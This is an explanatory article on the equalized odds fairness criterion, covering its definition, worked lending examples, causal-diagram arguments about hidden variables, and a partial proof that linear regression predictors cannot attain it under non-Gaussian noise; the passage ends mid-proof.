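# Equalized odds: what the fairness criterion requires and when a causal regression model makes it unattainable

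## What equalized odds requires of a predictor

Equalized odds is a criterion for judging whether a predictor discriminates between groups of people. A predictor is any rule that uses facts about a person to guess something still unknown, such as whether they will repay a loan. It meets equalized odds if, once the true outcome is known, the guess gives no further information about the person's race, sex or other protected attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion for machine learning, where a computer builds the predictor from records of past cases. Researchers have since proved that for some kinds of data, no useful predictor of a given type can meet it.

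### The definition

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender who wants to know which applicants will repay their loans. The outcome Y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. The protected attribute A is the applicant's sex or race. The features X are whatever else the lender knows, perhaps education, housing history, languages spoken and household size. The predictor takes X, and sometimes A, and returns a prediction Ŷ.

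Deleting A from the inputs does not keep it out of the predictions. Languages spoken may give away an applicant's ethnicity, and weak hints add up: the textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, in which no single website identifies a user's sex but many together come close. A test for discrimination therefore has to look at the predictions themselves. Hardt and his co-authors required that Ŷ and A be independent conditional on Y, or in symbols:

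Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

Two variables are independent when knowing one does not help in guessing the other. "Conditional on Y" means that this has to hold among people who share the same outcome. The lender therefore checks past applicants who repaid separately from those who defaulted, and in neither set may the prediction help anyone guess an applicant's group. Equalized odds does allow the prediction to help when the two sets are combined. For example, if women repay more often than men, a prediction of repayment is some evidence that the applicant is a woman.

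The same condition goes by several other names, among them separation, error rate balance and disparate mistreatment.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

When Y, Ŷ and A each take two values, the definition comes down to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (y = 1), which is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and the same false positive rate (y = 0), which is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. Both rates match across groups in the following invented population.

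| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repayers (Y = 1) | 800 | 500 |
| Repayers approved | 640 | 400 |
| Defaulters (Y = 0) | 200 | 500 |
| Defaulters approved | 20 | 50 |
| **True positive rate** | 640 / 800 = 80% | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 20 / 200 = 10% | 50 / 500 = 10% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 66% | 45% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 97% | 89% |

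In both groups, repayers have an 80% chance of getting a loan and defaulters have a 10% chance. The lender still approves 66% of the first group and 45% of the second. This gap comes entirely from the groups' base rates, since 80% of the first group repays and 50% of the second does.

Hardt and his co-authors also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for repayers. Equalized odds is stricter when the predictor returns a score instead of a yes or no. The score's whole distribution among repayers must then be the same in both groups, and so must its distribution among defaulters. Woodworth and colleagues describe this as requiring the true and false positive rates to match at every threshold the lender might choose, and call it an extremely strong constraint.

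### Continuous outcomes

The definition also applies to variables with more than two values. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) apply it to regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity, and allow A to be continuous too, such as a measure of a district's ethnic make-up.

Suppose the lender wants to predict how much of a 10,000-dollar loan each applicant will repay. Among applicants who repay 6,000 dollars, some predictions will be too high and others too low. Equalized odds requires the distribution of these predictions to be the same in every group, and likewise for every other amount repaid. A continuous outcome therefore requires matching a whole distribution across groups at each of infinitely many values of Y, rather than satisfying the two equations for a yes-or-no outcome.

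Many practical methods require less than equalized odds. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) mentions one relaxation, which requires only that the average prediction at each value of Y, and possibly the variance, be the same across groups. Predictions with equal averages can still be distributed differently. Suppose that among people who repay 6,000 dollars, group 1's predictions all lie between 5,500 and 6,500 and group 2's run from 4,000 to 8,000, with both averaging 6,000. Among these people, a prediction of 7,500 can only belong to someone in group 2, and a lender who approves only those with predictions above 7,000 would approve nobody from group 1.

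Comparing overall error is weaker in another way. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, a 2025 paper, defines equalized odds for regression using a measure of the model's performance in each group. A predictor that guesses $500 too high for everyone in one group and $500 too low for everyone in the other has the same squared error in both, but its predictions still reveal the group.

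Woodworth and colleagues proposed a further relaxation that matters for the proofs about linear models. They call it equalized correlations, and for a prediction R it reads:

cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A)

Here cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables rise and fall together, and var is the variance. The equation requires the prediction to vary with A exactly as much as its linear relation to Y would account for. This condition is generally easier to satisfy than equalized odds. The two are equivalent when X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian (they follow a bell curve in several dimensions) and the predictor is linear, because covariances fully describe the dependence between jointly Gaussian variables. With other distributions, a predictor can satisfy the equation and still fail equalized odds.

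The full criterion is also difficult to check on real data. *Comparative Separation* (2026) notes that the usual measures for regression rely on extra models to estimate probability densities, and that these models can add errors to the evaluation.

### Why not demographic parity?

The obvious alternative in 2016 was demographic parity, which requires the prediction to be unconditionally independent of A. The lender would have to approve the same share of each group, whatever the groups' repayment records. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections, crediting both to earlier work on fairness. First, a lender could comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates were equal. This might happen without any ill will if the lender had little data on one of the groups. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction. In the population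 above, a lender with perfect foresight would break the rule by approving 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2.

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. If Ŷ = Y, the outcome determines the prediction, so people with the same outcome get the same prediction whatever their group. Every group has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. People still give this as a reason for choosing the criterion, as in *FairReweighing* (2025), a method for training regression models. Hardt and colleagues added an argument about incentives. Under equalized odds, a lender that predicts badly for a minority cannot leave that minority alone to bear the harm from its errors; it has to accept worse decisions for every group or find better data.

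"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares a lender's profits under different fairness criteria, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. It treats race as the protected attribute and assumes that the lender profits when fewer than 18% of borrowers default. The lender keeps 69.8% of the maximum profit under demographic parity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 92.8% under equal opportunity. Equalized odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity does because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

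Baer and colleagues doubt the argument from perfect prediction, with good reason. Repayment depends partly on events that no application form contains, such as an illness the following spring, so no predictor will match Y for every applicant. The best available predictor returns the expected outcome given A and X, and Baer and colleagues argue that it will generally fail equalized odds. A predictor with Ŷ = Y is guaranteed to satisfy the criterion, but that doesn't establish whether an imperfect one can.

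### Calibration within groups and predictive parity

Two other criteria often appear alongside equalized odds, and both reverse its conditioning. Equalized odds compares the predictions of people with the same outcome, whereas calibration within groups compares the outcomes of people with the same prediction. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same repayment rate, or the same average repayment, in every group. Baer and colleagues use a stricter version for probabilities, under which, for example, exactly 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 must repay in every group.

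Predictive parity is the version for yes-or-no predictions. It requires equal precision across groups, where precision is the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. The lender in the table has equal error rates but fails predictive parity, because its precision is 97% for one group and 89% for the other. Unequal base rates cause this gap, and there are proofs that the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity is general.

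### What the criterion takes for granted

The recorded outcome Y can reflect the biases of the people who record it. Suppose that a bank's staff give white borrowers an extra month before recording a default. A predictor that reproduced those records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and carry the staff's favouritism into new decisions. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) argues that because equalized odds depends on the recorded outcome, it can perpetuate whatever bias the record already contains. Demographic parity does not use Y, so it does not have this particular weakness.

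Tang and Zhang explicitly assume that the recorded data are unbiased, and analyze only any bias the predictor adds. They illustrate the assumption with a music school that admits violinists. One can ask whether the committee followed its own procedure without bias, and also whether that procedure was reasonable. Hardt and colleagues likewise told users to choose a reliable target variable, and warned that passing the test does not prove fairness.

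Even when outcomes are recorded accurately, someone has to choose which outcome to predict. In the credit data, "default" meant falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, about 18% of people defaulted by this definition, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was around 2%. A predictor with equal error rates across groups for one of these outcomes may not have them for the other.

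### Too little data, or no predictor to find

A lender that finds its predictor violates equalized odds cannot tell from the violation alone whether a fairer predictor exists. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case where one does. Let the protected attribute A agree with the outcome Y for 95% of people, and let a single feature X agree with Y for 90%, with X and A unrelated among people who have the same outcome. A predictor chosen only for accuracy ignores X and repeats A, so it approves all of one group and none of the other, which is an extreme violation of equalized odds. The predictor that repeats X satisfies equalized odds exactly and is wrong for only 10% of people.

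Suppose now that the lender does ask. There are two quite different reasons why it might still fail.

It may have too little data. Woodworth and colleagues show that a finite sample can neither ensure exact equalized odds in the population nor verify it. Sometimes a sample cannot even display it. With two repayers from one group and three from the other, the approval rate among repayers can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only if the lender approves all five or none of them. They therefore work with approximate versions, and they calculated how large a sample is enough to tell a predictor with equal rates from one whose rates differ by some margin α, with probability of error at most δ:

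n > 16 · log(32/δ) / (α² · p)

where p is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the lending table that is group 1's defaulters, a tenth of all applicants. To detect a gap of ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 103,000 applicants. This is a worst-case guarantee and a real audit could probably manage with far fewer, but the way it scales is instructive: halving the gap quadruples the sample, and so does making the rarest combination four times rarer.

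Noise affects small groups most. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard audits of small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, often flag violations that are only noise, while audits with fixed thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. A predictor can also look fairer on its training data than it is on new cases, which *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) treats as the fairness counterpart of overfitting. All of these problems shrink as the amount of data grows.

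The other possible reason is that no predictor of the kind the lender is willing to use can satisfy equalized odds, however many records the lender collects. Tang and Zhang call this the question of attainability, meaning whether there is a predictor whose violation goes to zero in the limit of unlimited data. They stress that the problem is easy to overlook. A lender who has trained for equalized odds and attributes the remaining gap to sampling error may deploy a system that could never have met the criterion.

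Whether equalized odds is attainable depends on which predictors the lender allows, and allowing more of them can never make it unattainable if it was attainable before. The lender might allow only linear formulas, or any deterministic predictor, which always gives the same answer for the same A and X. It might also allow randomized predictors, which leave part of the decision to chance. Hardt and colleagues used randomization to adjust a finished predictor so that it satisfied equalized odds.

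A lender who approves everyone meets equalized odds, and so does one who approves nobody or flips a coin for each applicant. These trivial predictors ignore A and X, so they satisfy the criterion on any data. The impossibility proofs therefore cover only nontrivial predictors. Woodworth and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that, for many distributions and hypothesis classes, the only deterministic predictors that satisfy equalized odds may be constant ones.

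### Causal diagrams

An auditor can check equalized odds with three columns of data: the prediction, the outcome and the protected attribute. Whether any predictor *could* pass depends on more than that, because it turns on how the features, the attribute and the outcome influence one another. A causal diagram is a way of drawing those influences. Each variable is a point, each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. Baer and colleagues draw the lending case roughly like this:

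race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

race → hair colour

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it can carry statistical dependence from one end to the other, and blocked if it can't. Whether it is open depends on the role of the variables in between and on whether the analyst conditions on them, which means comparing only people who have the same values of those variables.

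| Middle variable | Example | Without conditioning on it | After conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | race → **credit rating** → repayment | open | blocked |
| Confounder | hair colour ← **race** → credit rating | open | blocked |
| Collider | credit rating → **repayment** ← interest rate | blocked | open |

A mediator transmits the effect of one variable to another. In this diagram, credit rating is the mediator because race affects repayment only through it, so among people with the same rating, knowing their race doesn't further help predict who repays. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Race is a confounder of hair colour and credit rating, which are associated across the whole population although neither affects the other. The association disappears within a single racial group.

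Colliders work the opposite way, since conditioning on one opens the path between its causes. Suppose that half of all applicants have a poor credit rating, that half pay a high interest rate, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that applicants default if, and only if, at least one of these applies to them. Among defaulters, everyone with a low interest rate must have a poor rating, but only half of those with a high rate do. Restricting attention to defaulters has therefore made two unrelated causes related. Conditioning on something further downstream, such as a letter from a debt collector, also opens the path.

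A longer path is blocked if it is blocked at any one point. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given whatever the analyst has conditioned on. An open path usually produces dependence, but influences along two paths can cancel, as when race raises some quantity by two units along one path and lowers it by two along another. Researchers often assume that no such exact cancellation occurs, an assumption they call faithfulness. This is reasonable for data that nobody arranged but less safe for a predictor, because a designer who gives the predictor A as an input may be able to produce a cancellation on purpose.

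The same rules apply to unmeasured variables. A hidden mediator is an unmeasured variable that A affects and that in turn affects Y. Family savings might be one if race affects them and the lender never asks about them. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured common cause of A and Y. Baer and colleagues give the example of a car insurer for whom a driver's personality influences both their religion and their chance of an accident. A predictor is sure to meet equalized odds if conditioning on Y blocks every path between A and Ŷ, including paths through unmeasured variables.

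## Arguments from causal diagrams: how hidden variables break equalized odds

If a predictor Ŷ uses only the features X, its only arrow in the causal diagram comes from X. Every path from A to Ŷ therefore passes through X, so the diagram guarantees equalized odds if conditioning on Y blocks every path between A and X. Whether it does depends on Y's position in the diagram.

### The outcome causes the feature

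A → Y → X

Baer and colleagues describe a company that wants to advertise a programming job to web users who are programmers. Y is whether a user is a programmer, and X is whether the user has visited Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Gender affects who becomes a programmer, but male and female programmers are equally likely to visit the site. Y is then a mediator, and conditioning on Y blocks the only path from gender to X.

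Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women are programmers, and that 80% of programmers and 5% of non-programmers visit the site. If the company advertises to all visitors, it reaches 80% of programmers and 5% of non-programmers among both men and women, which satisfies equalized odds. Overall, it reaches 27.5% of men and 12.5% of women, but that gap comes from the base rates. Visits to Pinterest, an image-sharing site, are related to programming only through gender in this example, so a predictor that used them would violate equalized odds.

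Satisfying equalized odds doesn't show that the base rates are fair. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan explain that substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone have enough opportunity to develop the qualifications for a position. A company can therefore satisfy equalized odds while girls lack that opportunity because their society discourages them from programming.

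Baer and colleagues consider this arrangement the natural use for equalized odds, but a rare one. People mostly predict future events from facts they already know. For example, whether an applicant repays next year cannot affect what is on the application form today.

### The feature causes the outcome

A → X → Y

In Baer and colleagues' lending example, race affects an applicant's credit rating, which affects repayment. The path from race to the prediction Ŷ is race → credit rating → Ŷ. Repayment is not on that path, so conditioning on repayment does not block it.

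Suppose that 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 have a good rating. In both groups, 90% of people with a good rating repay, compared with 40% of those with a poor rating. The lender approves everyone with a good rating.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved (good rating) | 800 | 500 |
| Repayers approved | 720 of 800 | 450 of 650 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 200 | 50 of 350 |
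| **True positive rate** | 90% | 69% |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 14% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |

The lender treats everyone with the same rating alike, and the rating is equally reliable in both groups. But some people with poor ratings would repay, and poor ratings are more common in group 2, so the lender turns down a larger share of that group's would-be repayers.

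The diagram does not show how large a violation will be. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a hiring test with the same structure. 80% of men and 20% of women have a degree in mathematics, and the rest have one in statistics. The pass rate is 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians. A predictor that reports these rates gives men an average of 0.506 and women 0.494, which exactly matches the real difference in pass rates. The best yes-or-no predictor passes every mathematician and fails every statistician, so it passes 80% of men and 20% of women. Both predictors violate equalized odds.

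### A hidden mediator

A → H → Y ← X

A feature with no connection to race can also fail equalized odds. In the lending example, the interest rate on the loan affects repayment but is unrelated to race. If the hidden mediator H is family savings, repayment Y is a collider on the path race → H → Y ← interest rate, so conditioning on Y opens the path.

Suppose 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 have savings. In each group, half of those with savings and half of those without pay a low interest rate. Applicants repay only if they have both savings and a low rate. The lender approves everyone with a low rate.

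| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved (low rate) | 500 | 500 |
| Repayers approved | 400 of 400 | 200 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 of 600 | 300 of 800 |
| **True positive rate** | 100% | 100% |
| **False positive rate** | 17% | 37.5% |

The lender approves exactly half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, but its false positive rates differ widely between the groups. Most people in group 1 have savings, so those who default usually do so because of a high interest rate. People in group 2 more often default because they lack savings, whatever rate they pay. Among defaulters, a low rate is therefore evidence that someone belongs to group 2.

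A lender who checked each feature for a link with race would find none here. Asking about savings would help in this invented population, because the lender could then predict repayment perfectly, but in general it would not. Baer and colleagues' version includes a measured mediator, the credit rating, and the interest rate still fails equalized odds. A lender who used both savings and the credit rating still could not foresee illnesses and job losses.

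### A hidden confounder

A ← H → Y ← X

The arrow between A and H can also point the other way, as in Baer and colleagues' insurance example, where H is a driver's personality, A is their religion and Y is whether they have an accident. If X is whether the roads near the driver's home ice over in winter, and this has nothing to do with personality or religion, then conditioning on accidents links the icy roads to personality and so to religion. The arithmetic is the same as for savings and interest rates, because H is not a collider whichever way its arrow to A points.

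An analyst with only records of A, X and Y cannot tell a hidden mediator from a hidden confounder, but can expect equalized odds to fail in both cases because Y is a collider either way. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) calls a variable a "definite collider" if it is a collider in every diagram consistent with what the analyst knows.

The two diagrams differ in what they imply about fairness, because race affects repayment in the first, whereas religion affects nothing in the second. Baer and colleagues also consider an insurer who uses past traffic tickets, which depend on personality. A predictor based on tickets fails equalized odds too, because the path religion ← personality → tickets stays open. They see nothing wrong with using the tickets, since changing a driver's religion would not change the prediction.

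### A noisy record of a hidden state

A → H → X, with H → Y

In practice, the company in the first example would not know who is a programmer. Baer and colleagues therefore give a more realistic version, in which being a programmer is a hidden state H and the recorded outcome Y is whether the user clicks on the advertisement. Conditioning on clicks does not block the path gender → programmer → Stack Exchange, because a click is only a rough sign that a user is a programmer.

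If 20% of programmers and 2% of other people click, the earlier numbers imply that 81% of the men who click are programmers, compared with 53% of the women who click. As a result, 66% of the men who click have visited Stack Exchange, but only 44% of the women. Among people who don't click, the figures are 24% for men and 11% for women. The company still advertises to the same people, and they behave as before, but it violates equalized odds when clicks are the outcome. This violation shrinks as the record matches the hidden state more closely.

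### How a predictor can escape

Ashurst and colleagues note that an open path almost always produces dependence if the probabilities are random, and current work such as *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) still assumes faithfulness. But a lender chooses its predictor deliberately. If it may use A as an input, it can adjust the direct route from A to the prediction until it cancels the route through X. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors.

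The lender who looks only at interest rates could satisfy equalized odds in this way. Suppose it still approves everyone with a low rate, but also approves a random quarter of the people in group 1 with a high rate. That adds 125 approvals, so group 1 now has 225 approved defaulters out of 600, or 37.5%, the same as group 2. The true positive rates are still 100%, so the lender meets the criterion exactly.

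All 125 extra borrowers are certain to default. The lender has met the criterion by making worse decisions about group 1, without helping group 2. Baer and colleagues find something similar in a linear model with bell-curve noise. The right coefficients cancel the dependence on race, but the lender may also have to add random noise to some groups' predictions. They compare this to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps the talented.

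The diagram alone does not reveal this exception, because an arrow from A to the prediction adds an open path, which makes failure look more likely. Diagrams therefore give strong reason to expect failure when the predictor cannot use A, and weaker reason when it can. Proving that no predictor of a given kind can cancel the paths requires knowing the equations behind the arrows.

### Is failing the test a fault?

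Baer and colleagues go further and argue that equalized odds is the wrong thing to want. Their objection rests on the best available prediction, the expected outcome given A and X:

θ = E[Y | A, X]

They call θ the signal. When the features come before the outcome, conditioning on Y generally leaves open a path between A and θ, as it did for the credit rating. A lender who reported a 90% chance of repayment for every good rating and 40% for every poor one would be exactly right, yet violate equalized odds. Baer and colleagues conclude that equalized odds is "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion".

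They propose to condition on the signal instead, and call the result parity by signal:

Ŷ ⊥ A | θ

Among applicants with the same expected outcome θ, the prediction must give no further information about race. The lender who approves everyone with a good rating meets this requirement, but a lender who decides by hair colour does not, because hair colour still indicates race among people with the same rating. In practice nobody knows θ, so Baer and colleagues suggest comparing a prediction with another one that is probably more accurate. They interpret an existing test of police searches in this way. The test checks whether officers search people of some races at a lower probability of finding contraband than they require for others.

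Parity by signal also has a serious weakness, because the signal depends on which facts the lender has collected. If the lender knows almost nothing about the members of a minority, they will all have much the same θ. The lender can then refuse every one of them, including those who would have repaid, and still satisfy parity by signal. Under equalized odds, those refusals would count against the lender.

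Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a music school where half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. On the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass, whatever their sex. The school tries to predict the final result from an initial test, which is passed by all high-aptitude men, 90% of high-aptitude women, and 5% of low-aptitude students of either sex. The best prediction from the initial result and the student's sex averages 0.5 for both men and women, which matches their actual pass rates. But among students who go on to pass the final test, it averages 0.87 for men and 0.79 for women.

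Baer and colleagues could say that the school has made the best possible use of what it knows. A woman who goes on to pass could reply that she got a lower prediction because the initial test is worse at identifying talent in women. Defenders of equalized odds start from her complaint. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) presents a similar intuition about crime prediction, though only as a first impression. If an algorithm wrongly flags Black people as dangerous more often than white people, it seems to burden innocent Black people unfairly. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives also supports the woman's complaint, because the school can improve its test and she cannot.

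The dispute is over which people count as alike. The conference presentation *Fair equality of chances* describes a general principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage should have the same expectation of getting it, regardless of group. If the true outcome justifies the advantage, this principle amounts to equalized odds under certain conditions. Baer and colleagues instead compare people with the same expected outcome. Their approach is practical because a lender can act on an expectation but cannot know in advance who will repay.

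Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much weight unequal errors deserve. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, considers a related measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and argues that a difference between groups in this ratio is not itself unfair but gives important reasons to suspect unfairness. Her view fits the diagrams best. The lender who goes by credit ratings and the music school both have unequal error rates that deserve a closer look, but only the school has an obvious defect to fix, since its test works badly for women and the lender has not misused any information.

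### Two situations that no audit can separate

Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds oblivious because it depends only on Ŷ, Y and A. They constructed two lending scenarios to show what any oblivious test will miss.

In the first scenario, the lender knows a stand-in for race, X₁, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. It also knows the applicant's financial activity, X₂, which is related to race only through repayment. In the second scenario, the lender knows the applicant's wealth, X₃. Race affects wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone.

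| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | A → X₁ and A → Y → X₂ | A → X₃ → Y |
| Most accurate score | X₁ + X₂ | X₃ |
| Most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds | X₂ | X₃ − A |

In the first scenario, the most accurate score looks like racial profiling, because applicants of different races get different scores even when their financial activity is the same. Equalized odds corrects this by removing the stand-in for race. In the second scenario, the most accurate score depends only on wealth. Equalized odds makes it depend on race as well, so equally wealthy applicants of different races get different scores.

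Hardt and colleagues then chose the probabilities so that the two scenarios produce identical data. They code both A and Y as −1 or 1, with the two races equally common. In the first scenario:

- X₁ = A
- P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)), so about 88% of one race repays and 12% of the other
- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise follows a standard bell curve

The most accurate score is then A + Y + noise. Within each race, its distribution is a mixture of two bell curves, centred on a + 1 for people who repay and a − 1 for people who default.

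For the second scenario, they gave wealth this same mixture within each race and set the chance of repayment, given wealth x, to 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). Someone whose most accurate score is x in the first scenario has the same chance of repayment. In both scenarios, race adds no information about repayment once that score is known, so the joint distribution of race, score and outcome is the same. The fair score also matches, because in both scenarios it is the most accurate score minus A.

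An auditor with unlimited records of race, repayment and both scores could not tell which causal scenario produced them. Seeing the features would not help much either, because a single dataset could contain all three features, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and be consistent with both scenarios.

Kilbertus and colleagues used the same two scenarios to prove a more general result about "unresolved discrimination". They start from a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts department choice as a legitimate explanation treats it as a "resolving variable". A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if A affects it through a path that contains no resolving variable. If wealth is a resolving variable, the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination in the first scenario but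 not in the second. They conclude that no criterion based only on the observed data can generally determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when the data include the features and someone has decided which of them are resolving variables.

The proof depends on an exact cancellation, without which the two diagrams would produce different distributions. An analyst who could rule out such cancellations might be able to tell some causal structures apart.

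### Splitting an error-rate gap into its causes

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) shows how an analyst who assumes a causal diagram can divide a gap in error rates according to the paths in the diagram that produce it. The paper's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. In the paper's diagram, race affects prior convictions, both affect reoffending, and characteristics such as age are associated with race without being caused by it.

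They first imagine a population in which race, prior convictions and age group are perfectly correlated. A predictor that uses only race will then have the same error-rate gaps as one that uses only convictions or only age, although only the first uses race directly.

To separate such cases, Zhang and Bareinboim take white defendants who did not reoffend and ask what would have happened under different conditions:

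- **The direct part** is how much their chance of a high-risk prediction would change if the predictor received "Black" as their race and everything else stayed the same.
- **The indirect part** is how much it would change if the predictor still received "white", but their prior convictions were what they would have been had they been Black.
- **The spurious part** compares them with Black defendants who did not reoffend, and asks what difference in predictions would remain if both groups had been white. It captures associations that race does not cause.

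The three parts account for the whole gap:

gap = direct part − indirect part − spurious part

The formula has minus signs because it measures the direct part for a change from white to Black and the other two parts for a change from Black to white. It holds whatever form the equations behind the diagram take.

The interest-rate lender's gap of 21 percentage points is entirely spurious. The lender does not use race, so the direct part is zero, and race does not affect the interest rate, so the indirect part is also zero. The gap comes from conditioning on repayment.

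In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one predictor for accuracy alone and another under a constraint that halved the gap in false positive rates. Both predictors were 90.4% accurate, and the gap shrank from −0.476 to −0.238. But the direct part of the gap grew from 0.381 to 0.620. By their formula, the indirect and spurious parts together contributed about −0.86 in both predictors. The constraint had reduced the total gap by making the predictor depend *more* on the protected attribute, offsetting the other two parts. When they instead required each of the three parts to halve, the total gap again halved and accuracy fell only to 90.1%.

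The method depends on assumptions that an analyst cannot fully test with data. With a complete causal model, including every equation and the noise distribution, the analyst can calculate all three parts. With only a diagram, the analyst has to find a set of measured variables that blocks every non-causal path from race and the outcome to the features that either of them affects. The set must include all of the predictor's other features and exclude variables on the causal paths the analyst wants to measure.

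No such set exists for COMPAS, because prior convictions affect reoffending directly and no third variable can block a direct arrow. The same problem arises whenever a predictor uses a mediator that directly affects the outcome, as when a lender uses credit ratings. Zhang and Bareinboim dropped prior convictions from the predictor, which let them estimate the direct part and reduce it to −0.001, with an accuracy of 72.1%. A predictor that kept prior convictions and nearly equalized the false positive rates was 73.7% accurate, but they could not estimate the direct part for it.

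## Proof in a linear regression model with a hidden variable

Causal diagrams alone don't rule out that a lender could satisfy equalized odds by giving the predictor A as an input and tuning the predictor until the paths cancel. Tang and Zhang proved that, in a model where every relationship is a straight line plus random noise, no linear predictor that uses the features can satisfy equalized odds unless the noise is normally distributed.

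### The model

The model has three equations:

X = qA + E_X

H = bA + E_H

Y = cX + dH + E_Y

In a lending example, A is the ethnic make-up of the applicant's district, X is a credit score, H is family savings, which the lender never asks about, and Y is the amount repaid. Each variable is measured relative to its average, so it can be negative. The constants q and b set how strongly A affects X and H, and c and d set how strongly X and H affect Y. The E terms are noise, representing all other influences on X, H and Y. The model assumes A and the three noise terms are mutually independent.

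The lender predicts repayment with a linear formula:

Ŷ = αA + βX, where β is not zero

The lender can't see H, but can substitute its equation into the one for Y:

Y = cX + bdA + E, where E = E_Y + dE_H

E is the part of repayment that neither the credit score nor the district explains. The most accurate prediction is therefore cX + bdA.

### The theorem

Tang and Zhang's theorem has five conditions:

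- X affects Y, so c ≠ 0.
- A and Y are associated, so qc + bd ≠ 0. This sum is A's total effect on Y through the credit score and savings together.
- The probability densities of E_X and E are positive everywhere, so no value of the noise is impossible.
- The logarithms of these two densities are three times differentiable.
- At most one of E_X and E is Gaussian.

If all five conditions hold, the prediction depends on A given Y for every α and every nonzero β. If β = 0, αA still determines A unless α is also zero, so only constant predictions satisfy equalized odds.

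The third and fourth conditions exclude uniform noise, whose density is zero outside an interval, and Laplace noise, whose density isn't differentiable at its peak. Tang and Zhang use both kinds of noise in their simulations, which therefore test the conclusion slightly outside the theorem's conditions.

The last condition, that E is not Gaussian, holds if the noise in either repayment or savings is not Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if each of them is.

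### The proof

The proof is simpler after dividing the prediction by β, which changes its scale but not what it reveals about A. Write r for α/β and P for the rescaled prediction X + rA. The model then gives:

P = sA + E_X, where s = q + r

Y = cP + tA + E, where t = bd − cr

Here s is how much of A the prediction contains, and t is how much A still adds to repayment once the prediction is known. The lender can choose r to make either one zero, but not both, because cs + t = qc + bd, which isn't zero.

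Both s and t can link A to the prediction. If s isn't zero, the prediction contains A directly. If t isn't zero, A and P both contribute to Y, so Y is a collider and conditioning on it connects them. If either link exists, the lender can satisfy equalized odds only if the other exists too and the two cancel for every combination of values. The rest of the proof shows when that can happen.

1. A, E_X and E are independent, so their joint density is the product of three separate densities. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the logarithms of the densities of A, E_X and E. Then

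   log p(a, p, y) = f₁(a) + f₂(p − sa) + f₃(y − cp − ta)

2. P and A are independent given Y exactly when the joint density is a function of a and y multiplied by a function of p and y. The logarithm is then a sum of two such functions, and differentiating it once in p and once in a gives zero. Applied to the formula in step 1, this requires

   ct · f₃″(y − cp − ta) = s · f₂″(p − sa)

   The left side comes from the collider and the right side from the direct link.

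3. The right side does not contain y, so differentiating both sides in y gives

   ct · f₃‴(y − cp − ta) = 0

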